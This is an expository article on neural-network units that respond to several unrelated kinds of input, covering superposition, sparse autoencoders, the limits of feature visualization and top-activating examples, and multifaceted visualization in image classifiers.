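# Network Units That Respond to Several Kinds of Input, and How Interpretability Methods Miss This

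## Units, classes and the inputs they respond to

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a body of examples, and no one decides what the function's inner parts should stand for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those parts compute. Much of this research starts by asking which inputs make a single part respond. Many parts respond to several quite different kinds of input, but the two most common tools for answering the question tend to find one kind and miss the others.

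### Units, activations and classes

A unit is one number that the network computes between its input and output, and its activation is the value that number takes for a particular input. The standard unit is a neuron, which multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks for images rely on convolutional channels, where one small detector slides across the picture. A channel produces a number for every position, so researchers who want a single activation take an average or pick one position.

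The last layer of a classifier has one output class unit for each label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a variant of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The network has 1,000 output class units because ImageNet, the collection it was trained on, sorts about 1.3 million photographs under 1,000 labels. The value of the unit for the label "grocery store" is the network's score for that label, and a final step, the softmax, converts all 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. The grocery store unit has to give a high score to pictures that look very different from each other, such as rows of apples or artichokes, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop from the parking lot.

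Hidden units, which lie between the input and the last layer, have no labels to explain what they respond to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, a combination that matches no ImageNet label.

### Response modes

A response mode is a distinct cluster of similar inputs that all drive a unit above some high threshold. The number of modes depends on the threshold and on how finely one sorts the inputs (red apples and green apples might make one mode or two), so unlike the number of weights, it is not a fixed property of the unit. Still, any reasonable sorting would put the produce aisle and the storefront in separate modes, and likewise the cat and the car.

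The modes of the grocery store unit are facets, meaning that they look different but belong together under one recognizable concept. The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic, meaning that its modes strike people as unrelated. A monosemantic unit responds to a single concept, possibly through many facets. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues classify polysemantic units as a special case of "multifaceted" ones, a category that also includes a dog-head detector that works for heads facing left or right.

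Whether modes "belong together" is a human judgement, and it can be wrong. Imagine a unit that tracks the entropy of a gas. It rises when the gas warms up and also when two separate gases mix, so an observer who had never studied thermodynamics would see two unrelated triggers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give a real example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include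 a neuron's effect on the model in their definition. They call a neuron polysemantic only if inputs for two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both concepts.

A unit with several response modes is "multimodal" in the statistical sense, like a distribution with several peaks. Engineers use the word in an unrelated sense, for systems that take in more than one medium, usually text and images. InceptionV1 takes in only images, but its cat-and-car neuron has several response modes. The "Halle Berry" neuron, a well-known cell in the human brain, responds to photographs of the actress in costume and to her printed name. It responds to both images and text, and all its response modes are facets of one person.

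### Two ways of finding out what a unit detects

Activation maximization builds an input from scratch. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x, and R(x) for a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The method looks for

x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ],

that is, the image with the best balance of high activation and low penalty. It starts from random pixels. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which tells for every pixel how much the bracketed quantity would change if that pixel's colour shifted slightly, and then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that helps:

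x ← x + η · ∇[ a(x) − R(x) ],

where η sets the size of the step. After many steps the activation has climbed far above its value on the starting noise. People call the result a feature visualization.

Without the penalty, the steps usually produce fine-grained static that excites the unit strongly but shows nothing recognizable. Nguyen and colleagues used total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and jitter, which shifts the image slightly during the process to suppress patterns that depend on exact alignment. For class units, researchers normally maximize the score before the softmax rather than the probability after it. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of rival classes, which need not add anything from the target class to the image.

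Gradient steps climb whatever hill the starting point lies on. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which searches from many random starts usually ended in the same picture. For the grocery store unit the trouble takes another form as well: nothing in the formula specifies which facet to draw, so one region of the image can drift toward produce and another toward a storefront, and the outcome is a jumble. (Their remedy is to begin a separate search from each cluster of training images.)

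The other method uses existing inputs instead of generating new ones. It runs a collection of inputs x₁ to x_N, called a probe dataset, through the network and displays the dozen or so with the highest a(x), called the top-activating examples. These are natural images, so they are easy to read, but they can show only what the probe dataset contains, and the ranking discards everything below the cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cat-and-car neuron had activations around 10 for cat faces and around 8 for car fronts. In a probe dataset with thousands of cats, the top dozen images would all be cats, and an observer would label the neuron a "cat face detector" without seeing that it also responds to cars.

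Synthesized images and dataset examples partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Olah and colleagues argue that a synthesized image gives evidence of cause, since everything in it is there because it raised the unit's activation, while dataset examples test how the unit behaves in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus activates it. A photograph alone can leave it unclear whether the unit is reacting to the car or to the road beneath it. For their best-studied units, the curve detectors of InceptionV1, they assembled seven lines of evidence, including artificial test images and a reimplementation with hand-set weights, but still did not rule out a rare second stimulus.

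### Why a unit acquires several modes

Sometimes a unit has to respond to several kinds of input because its class label covers them all. The label "grocery store", for example, includes images of produce aisles, checkouts and storefronts. Training raises the unit's score on all of them, and a unit that responded to only one would lower the network's accuracy. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Over three layers, the network keeps a separate pathway for each direction, with each pathway inhibiting the other, and a later unit takes input from both. They call this pattern "unioning over cases".

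A hidden unit can also develop several modes because it contributes to many classes at once. In a network with 1,000 labels, a unit in a middle layer can feed into the scores for hundreds of them. If a higher activation on fur helps the network recognize terriers, and a higher activation on a very different pattern helps it recognize vans, training can strengthen both responses, provided other units carry enough information to tell terriers from vans in later layers.

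The best-known explanation for units whose modes seem unrelated is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a car", that the network represents by a direction in the space of activations. Two units give a plane. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold three or five that overlap. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, the overlaps seldom cause problems.

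Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A layer with two units has to store three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which are arrows from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The layer stores a colour as the sum of the three arrows, each scaled by the amount of its feature. The readout for each feature is the ReLU of the dot product between the stored vector and that feature's arrow.

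Full red alone gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negatives into zero, so the readout is exact. Full red and full green together land on (1/2, √3/2), which gives a readout of 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and 0 for blue. These values are too low, but the two nonzero ones match the colours present. All three at full strength cancel out to (0, 0), so white can't be distinguished from black. Similarly, a dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) is stored as the same vector as a salmon pink of (1, 2/3, 2/3). Sparsity matters because, if at most two features are ever active, every stored vector stands for exactly one colour.

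Inspecting the units one at a time can be misleading. Turning the triangle by 180 degrees leaves every readout unchanged, but the first unit now rises by 1/2 for both green and blue and falls for red. On its own, it looks like a detector for two unrelated colours.

Networks learn such arrangements during training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, spread out as a pentagon. With n units, only n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of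 nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. How reliably the features can be read out depends on how many are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread directions, a readout of this type can always identify which features are active if their number stays below roughly the square root of the number of units. If the active features are random, it can do so with high probability for somewhat larger numbers.

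Olah and colleagues believed they had observed InceptionV1 storing one feature in neurons that mainly detect another. One layer contains a dedicated car detector, which responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so a later layer could separate them again, and the network would have saved a neuron. The researchers thought the cat-and-car neuron was also a result of saving neurons in this way. This would make networks harder to interpret because the ambiguity multiplies along connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

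The most common way to undo such packing is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes the activations of one layer and computes values for a large dictionary of features, perhaps 4,000 for a layer of 512 units. Its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction and reconstructs the original activations approximately by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, which keeps nearly all the values at zero for any one input. On the colour example, a successful SAE would recover the three arrows. Many SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, but Barez and colleagues caution that many may play no causal part in what the model does. Each feature is also a unit, with an activation that researchers can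 maximize or use to rank examples, and it may have more than one response mode.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about why some units are observed to respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still unproven for large language models. They add that SAEs can find readable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not prove that superposition is present. Polysemantic units can arise in at least three other ways.

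A network may not align its features with individual units even when it has units to spare. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives some advantage to putting one feature on one unit, but the advantage is small when features seldom occur together, because sharing a unit then does little harm. The weights start out random, so one unit may happen to be the best match for two features, and training can then reinforce both. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that such collisions produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. A unit can also respond to several inputs because of the calculation it helps perform. For example, a small ReLU network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A unit that helps compute (x + y)² responds when either x or y is large,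 so it appears to have two meanings even though the network is handling just two quantities and has enough units for both.

Features may also not be directions. The account of superposition assumes that a stronger activation along the same direction means more of the same thing. This assumption fails in some networks. For example, multiplying all the activations of one InceptionV1 layer by a constant changes what the later layers recognize, whereas in a purely directional code it would change only how strongly they recognize it. When scale affects meaning in this way, a unit could take part in several meanings depending on the size of the whole activation pattern.

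The remaining possibility is that there are no features to find. A network that has to memorize many unrelated facts could store them in something like a lookup table, with each unit holding one binary digit of an arbitrary code. Each unit would be on for about half the entries, and those entries would have nothing in common. The known constructions need implausibly precise weights, so this is the least likely of the three possibilities in practice, except perhaps where a model is memorizing noise. Through 2025, superposition remained the favoured explanation over these alternatives for the clearest cases, in which a neuron fires strongly for things as unrelated as cats and cars.

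### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make the neuron famous, withdrew the interpretation. His essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and his co-authors misread both the neuron and the car-among-dogs circuit. For the circuit to be superposition, some later neuron would have to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, and he reports that none does. Instead of arbitrary packing, he proposes "recursive generalization", where a unit starts with one function and extends to related ones. For example, a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the end state would call the neuron polysemantic.

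According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. This contradicts *Zoom In*, which had held that the neuron responds to eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and not to "some subtle shared feature". AISafety.info, an introductory website, explains the standard test for such disputes using sleekness as an example. If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but the site says experiments of this type have turned up only cats and cars. A V shape is a better guess than sleekness, and it could be tested by showing the neuron bare V shapes, and cats and cars with the V removed. The V-shape account would have trouble explaining a response to furry legs, unless they also form a V.

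Cammarata's broader evidence is harder to dismiss. He retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements from later networks, keeping its size and training data the same. He rates 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons in the new version as easily interpretable, whereas he had found almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained interpretable, and the smaller ones had more general units, such as one for cars in general, where superposition would predict units that respond to unrelated things. However, the ratings are his own, and an interpretable retrained network does not show what a particular neuron in the original was doing. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models.

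Newer measurements on language models fall between the two positions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped the activations of neurons in a Qwen model by the computations they take part in. Most neurons had either one mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some were polysemantic, though they concede that this classification can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons do fire on unrelated inputs, but that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron could therefore still mean one thing in one context and another elsewhere, which a short list of top examples can hide. If Cammarata is right about the V, the cats and the cars are facets of one visual concept, but they still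 form two clusters of photographs, and an observer whose top dozen contained only cats would have missed the cars.

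## What the highest-scoring inputs can reveal in theory

Activation maximization and lists of top-activating examples both look for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Either search can fail, and even a perfect one may not show how the unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that, without strong prior knowledge of a unit, someone who knows its exact maximum and minimum cannot guarantee a better prediction of its response to other inputs than a guess that ignores where those extremes lie.

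### Two functions with the same extremes

The theorems treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, written as d numbers between 0 and 1, and outputs an activation, also scaled between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization provides an input x_min at which f is lowest, an input x_max at which f is highest, and the activations f_min and f_max at those two points. A decoder is any rule, such as a formula or a person's judgement, that uses this information to predict the activation for every possible input. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and true activations over all inputs.

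A trivial decoder predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every input. Its error is never more than half the range of f. For a visualization to be useful in the sense of the theorems, some decoder would have to improve on that bound.

The proof that none can guarantee to do so needs only two simple functions. Suppose the input is a single number, and the observer knows that the unit has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1. One function that fits stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line, reaching 1 at x = 1. Another climbs in a straight line from the start, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The four items are the same for both, so any decoder must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, however, the late riser is at 0 and the early riser is at 1. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other prediction is wrong by more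 than that for one of the two. (The flat stretches mean that each function also reaches an extreme at other points. Tilting them very slightly makes the extremes unique and hardly changes the gap.)

Geirhos and colleagues extend the construction to other extremes and to inputs with many dimensions. For every decoder and every unit, the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some other function with the same extremes. They also consider the easier task of predicting only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. For the same pair of functions, any prediction at x = 0.5 is wrong for one of them, because one is at its minimum there and the other at its maximum.

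Suppose the cat-and-car neuron, with its invented activations of 10 for cats and 8 for cars, is compared with a second neuron that is identical except that it ignores cars. Both reach their maximum at the same picture of a cat, and they also share a minimum if it involves neither cats nor cars. Even a perfect visualization of these extremes would therefore be the same for both neurons and could not show that the first one also responds to cars.

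### What prior knowledge would help

An observer who knows something about the type of function could rule out some alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues considered ten classes of function, from the case where the observer knows nothing about f to the case where the observer knows that f is constant.

| What the observer knows about f | Can the extremes fix f(x), even approximately? | Can they show whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
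|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some data distribution best | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upward everywhere) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
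| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The entry for a known limit on the rate of change, or Lipschitz constant, depends on how tight the limit is. In the example above, a limit of L = 1 would force f to be a straight line from 0 to 1, so the extremes would determine it completely. A limit of L = 2 allows both the late riser and the early riser. Convexity helps a little, lowering the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter at best, because a convex function cannot rise above the straight line between its minimum and its maximum.

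Surprisingly, an input with the highest score and one with the lowest may not determine even a simple affine function. With one variable, f(x) = ax + b is a straight line, so two points determine it. With two variables, f = ax₁ + bx₂ + c has three unknowns, and the two extreme values supply only two equations. For example, on the square where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, f = x₁ and f = 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

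The extremes determine a two-input affine function when they lie at neighbouring corners, because the function must then be constant in one input. The paper wrongly adds another exception by treating any function with its minimum at (0, 0) as recoverable. The functions x₁ and x₂ both have their minimum of 0 there and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so these extremes cannot distinguish them. The theorem still holds, and the correction slightly strengthens the negative result.

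The failure for affine functions also depends on the box-shaped limits on the input. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the input during the search could make such functions recoverable. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization and used a different constraint, searching among inputs of a fixed norm. For a first-layer unit that computes a weighted sum, the highest-scoring input is then proportional to the unit's weights. The method therefore works perfectly on these simplest units, although their weights can also be read directly.

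### How much the theorems prove about real networks

The theorems are worst-case results. They establish that every unit has a misleading partner, but not that training often produces one. The result for networks that best fit a data distribution is further from practice than it sounds, because the proof can use any distribution. For the late riser, for example, it uses one in which the inputs are spread evenly and labels are positive with exactly the probabilities that the late riser gives. The problem might be much less severe in networks trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem, although they argue that training would not avoid functions as simple as theirs.

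The researchers tested one prediction of the theory, that simpler units should be easier to understand from a visualization. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from a highly activating photograph, searched for inputs that raised the activation further, and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Over the first few steps, units with straighter paths were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and interpretability scores from an earlier study. The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and another measure of straightness showed essentially no correlation (0.02), so the support for the theory is slight.

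The theorems also concern predicting a unit's activation for every input, which is more than many observers need. Such prediction requires knowing the whole shape of the function, but finding a unit's response modes requires only one good example of each. A complete list of the function's local maxima, the points higher than everything around them, would provide those examples. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently close to them. The list is therefore not enough for prediction, though it could still show an observer that both cats and cars excite the unit. It is hard to know when the list is complete, because a unit with ten modes and a unit with eleven can produce the same ten pictures.

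Other ways of examining the network can supply information that the extremes leave out. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that recovers the weights of certain ReLU networks, up to the order and scale of the units, by choosing inputs and observing only the outputs. For the first layer, the number of queries needed is only slightly above the number of weights if all layers are equally wide. Inputs and outputs can therefore fully describe a function, but most of that information is lost when only the highest and lowest points are kept. Activation maximization normally needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, so its users usually have access to the weights as well, but they ignore them when they look only at the final picture.

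Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reached a similar conclusion about explanations of single decisions, such as why a model refused a particular loan. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a less complex set. The gradient at one point is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but it is if the model is known to have small gradients and little curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the point. The equivalent for a unit would be a limit on how it can behave or a report on many inputs instead of one. Even with such additions, an explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs, as *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves.

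### Whether the network processes visualizations like photographs

A visualization could still be a fair guide to ordinary networks if the worst case were rare. Geirhos and colleagues checked this on an unaltered InceptionV1, using output class units because the label specifies what each one should respond to. If a synthesized image of a cat shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers before the class score.

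For each pair of images, the researchers compared all the activations in a layer using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the activations rank in the same order for both images and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the results so that 1 was the level for pairs of photographs from the same class and 0 was the level for pairs from different classes. The test covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each. The researchers sampled the pairs because comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

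Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning they were no more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of other classes were. Similarity rose in the last third, as expected for layers close to the score that the search maximizes. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why synthesized images take an unusual path through the network. The researchers recomputed the reference points with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard models, and NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both, two photographs from the same class were still far more alike than a visualization and a photograph, except in the last few layers. However, visualizations may be less familiar to the network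 than anything in NINCO.

The low scores suggest that the search reaches high activations by a route that photographs seldom use. If so, the visualization belongs to a response mode that contains no natural images, and the modes that matter in practice may not appear at all. The scores would not be explained by each visualization showing only one facet of its class. A photograph of a storefront also shows only one facet of "grocery store", and the reference score for same-class photographs already includes pairs of a storefront with a produce aisle. A synthesized storefront should therefore score about as well as the photograph if the network processed it like a real one.

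*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with a different method of making images. Its search starts from a photograph and penalizes images whose activations in a chosen layer are too far from the photograph's. Conventional visualizations failed again, but these images passed, and on average they were even closer to photographs of the class than the photographs were to each other. This success is partly built in, because the penalty directly favors similar activations. Without the penalty, the images drifted toward conventional visualizations even though they had started from photographs. The method also explains a unit's response to only one chosen photograph at a time, so an observer who never chose a photograph of a car would still not see one.

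The check covers only one visualization method and the output units of one network, so visualizations of hidden units or of other networks could do better. Passing the check also would not prove that a visualization is right. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and all the cows in the training data stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check and still lead an observer to think the unit detects cows.

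### Modes that gradient ascent seldom reaches

In practice, an observer can miss a response mode for any of four reasons:

- its peak is lower than that of another mode;
- gradient ascent seldom starts in its basin, the set of starting points from which the steps lead up to that peak;
- inputs of its kind are rare in the probe dataset;
- the probe dataset contains no such inputs.

Running activation maximization several times from different random noise might help with the problem of basins, since different runs might end at different peaks, but finding a rarely reached mode can take many runs. Suppose 5 percent of random starts lead to a particular mode. The chance that ten independent starts all miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and it takes 59 starts to bring that chance below 5 percent. If only 1 percent of starts lead to the mode, it takes 299.

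Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit on small networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. Most of the starts gave roughly the same picture, with similar maximum activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a unit in the third layer is a complicated function that could easily have many modes. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units really had one dominant mode. Even exact agreement among all nine starts would not rule out a second mode, because nine starts would miss a mode that attracts 28 percent of starts about one time in twenty.

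Two other results in the same report suggest that the agreement depended on the data being simple. When Erhan and colleagues used patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer converged on a single best image. They also sampled inputs from one type of network while holding a chosen unit on. For units in the second layer of the digit network, the samples seemed to fall into one or two modes, and their average sometimes looked like two digits superimposed. The repeated starts they described were for units in the third layer, so these samples don't directly show that gradient ascent had missed something, but they do make units with two modes plausible even there.

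Later work on larger networks also found that searches tend to repeat their results. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, reports that different random starts often converge to similar images, and mentions a face unit that responds to both people and lions. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) tested ten random starts with a search that does not use gradients. The final activations were similar, with a standard deviation below 10 percent of their value, but the images differed in their pixels. Similar activations are weak evidence that a unit has only one peak, since a unit with two equally high peaks would also produce them.

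Differences between images are also hard to interpret. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes six runs that started from the same noise image with the same settings but produced six "similar yet different" pictures because of small variations in the computation. Any count of modes therefore depends on someone's judgment about whether two such pictures show two modes or the same mode twice.

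The proportion of starts that lead to a mode depends on the search method as well as the unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that describing an image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels leaves the peaks where they are but enlarges some basins and shrinks others. The share of starts that reach cars might be 5 percent with one description and 30 percent with another. Starting from training images, as Nguyen and colleagues did, also changes this share. Random noise is still a common starting point, and *SALVE* (2025) uses it to visualize the features of a sparse autoencoder.

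Mathematicians who search for all the peaks or valleys of a function have developed rules for deciding when to stop. One rule uses an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for unseen species. The chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If two images each appeared only once in 50 starts, the estimated chance that the next start finds something new would be 2/50, or 4 percent. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015) applied this approach to repelling points on a sphere, to estimate how many stable arrangements its gradient searches had not found. The estimate is least useful when every start gives the same picture, which is when an observer of units would most like to have it. If ten starts all agree, no image has appeared exactly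 once, so the estimated chance of something new is zero, even if 5 percent of starts would lead to a mode not yet found.

Other rules are more cautious but can require many searches. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) notes that some can require more than the square of the number of valleys already found, which for 20 valleys means more than 400 searches. Many applications can avoid these searches because they need only the best solution. For example, *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) sets aside rules for finding every optimum because its task is to find one better than those it already has. An observer looking for response modes cannot avoid the extra searches, because a lower peak may be the one that matters.

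Researchers can also search for varied inputs directly. *Feature Visualization* does this by synthesizing several images at once and adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) applied this idea to 256 units in an early layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and increased the reward for variety as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90 percent of the maximum. The images were much more varied than those from random restarts. Random restarts therefore understate how many different inputs can excite a unit.

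The choice of 90 percent still affects which modes can appear. With the invented figures of 10 for cats and 8 for cars, a batch with equal numbers of each would average 9, exactly at the limit. A mode with a peak of 5 could supply only a fifth of the batch. The reward can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* warns that unrelated details such as eyes may appear only because they make one image unlike the others.

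### Modes that a ranking leaves out

Top-activating examples avoid the problem of basins because the computer measures every input in the probe dataset, but the cutoff can still hide much of what a unit responds to. As an invented example, suppose a probe dataset contains a million inputs. Ten thousand are of kind A, and their activations follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Another 10,000 are of kind B, and their activations follow a normal distribution with mean 8 and the same standard deviation. The other 980,000 all produce activations below 8.

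Kind B is an important part of what the unit responds to. Half of its inputs produce activations above 8, a level that none of the 980,000 inputs of neither kind reach. But the 20 highest activations in the dataset all exceed about 12.9. That threshold is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean for kind A, so about one A input in 500 exceeds it. It is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for kind B, and only about one B input in two million exceeds it. The expected number of B inputs among the top 20 is therefore about 0.005, or one in every 200 datasets of this size.

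A larger dataset makes this worse. With ten times as many inputs of every kind, the top 20 start at about 13.5, and the expected number of B inputs among them falls to about 0.0015. The tail of the lower distribution thins out faster than the tail of the higher one, so a higher cutoff leaves a smaller share of B inputs.

Lengthening the list of top inputs helps only slowly. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts in a unit, collects many top activations because a longer list covers a wider range of strengths and may include more concepts. In the example, the observer would expect to see the first B only at an activation of about 11.7, after some 430 inputs of kind A. The top 1,000 inputs would contain about five Bs, which could easily look like noise.

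Sampling from a range of activations works much better. Of all the inputs above 8, about 9,770 are of kind A and 5,000 are of kind B, so a random 20 would include about seven of kind B. But the result depends on where the range begins. If the observer sampled only from activations above 10, the expected number of kind B would fall below one.

The normal distributions are a simplification with some empirical support. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that the activations of neurons in language models were roughly bell-shaped for different concepts. The overlap between concepts varied widely across neurons, from slight to almost complete. With more overlap than in the example, the top 20 would be more mixed.

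A mode can also disappear from the ranking when its peak is as high as the others. Suppose inputs of kinds A and B both produce activations with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, but there are 10,000 inputs of kind A and only 100 of kind B. Each place in the top 20 has about a 1 in 101 chance of going to a B, so the expected number of Bs is about 0.2, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 18 percent. Sampling from a range of activations does not help, because B makes up the same small share at every level. The observer would need about 300 examples for a 95 percent chance of finding a B, or a probe dataset with more balanced numbers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes this problem in the features of language models, where the inputs at high activation levels are so unevenly distributed that the description largely depends on which mode happens to be among the top examples.

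Top examples sometimes reveal more than one mode. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) shows a channel in an image network whose top-activating patches fall into two visually distinct clusters, with 54 and 44 percent of the patches. The calculations above suggest that this should happen only when both modes have similar peaks and are similarly common in the data. The study's index of polysemanticity also starts from the top patches, so it can find only units that meet those conditions. Most of the units it finds have two or three clusters, but they may have other modes that don't appear in the top patches.

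No sampling method can reveal a mode that is absent from the probe dataset. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* maps the activations that a million ImageNet photographs produce, and notes that such a map can show only what occurs in the sampled data. The remedy is to search other datasets, and some language-model neurons appear to mean different things depending on the collection of text. Activation maximization can in principle reach a mode that no dataset contains, but only if a search happens to start in that mode's basin.

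## Image classifiers: the facets of a class and of a hidden unit

Multifaceted feature visualization, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts a separate search from each cluster of photographs, so it can find kinds of input that a unit responds to but that searches from random starts miss. They studied an eight-layer network that newer image classifiers have surpassed, but they ran into most of the problems that later methods try to solve.

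### Starting from clusters of photographs

To draw the facets of an output class unit, the method takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs with that label and goes through six steps:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record its code, the activations of the 4,096 units in the seventh layer (the last one before the class scores).
2. Shorten each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes differ most.
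3. Arrange the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that puts photographs with similar codes close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which finds ten centres and assigns each photograph to the nearest one.
5. Average the 15 photographs closest to each centre, pixel by pixel, into one blurred image.
6. Run activation maximization from each of the ten blurred images instead of from random noise.

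Averages of 15 photographs worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200. The resulting pictures for one class could differ greatly. For the "movie theater" unit, the method produced pictures of rows of seats facing a stage, and of the outside of the building by day and by night. For the "bow tie" unit, it produced pictures of a tie on a white background, ties on one or two people, and cats wearing ties.

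Some pictures that strongly excited the "grocery store" unit excited another class unit even more. The network ranked "custard apple" first for one picture and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second for both. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a photograph of a fruit display could reasonably have either label.

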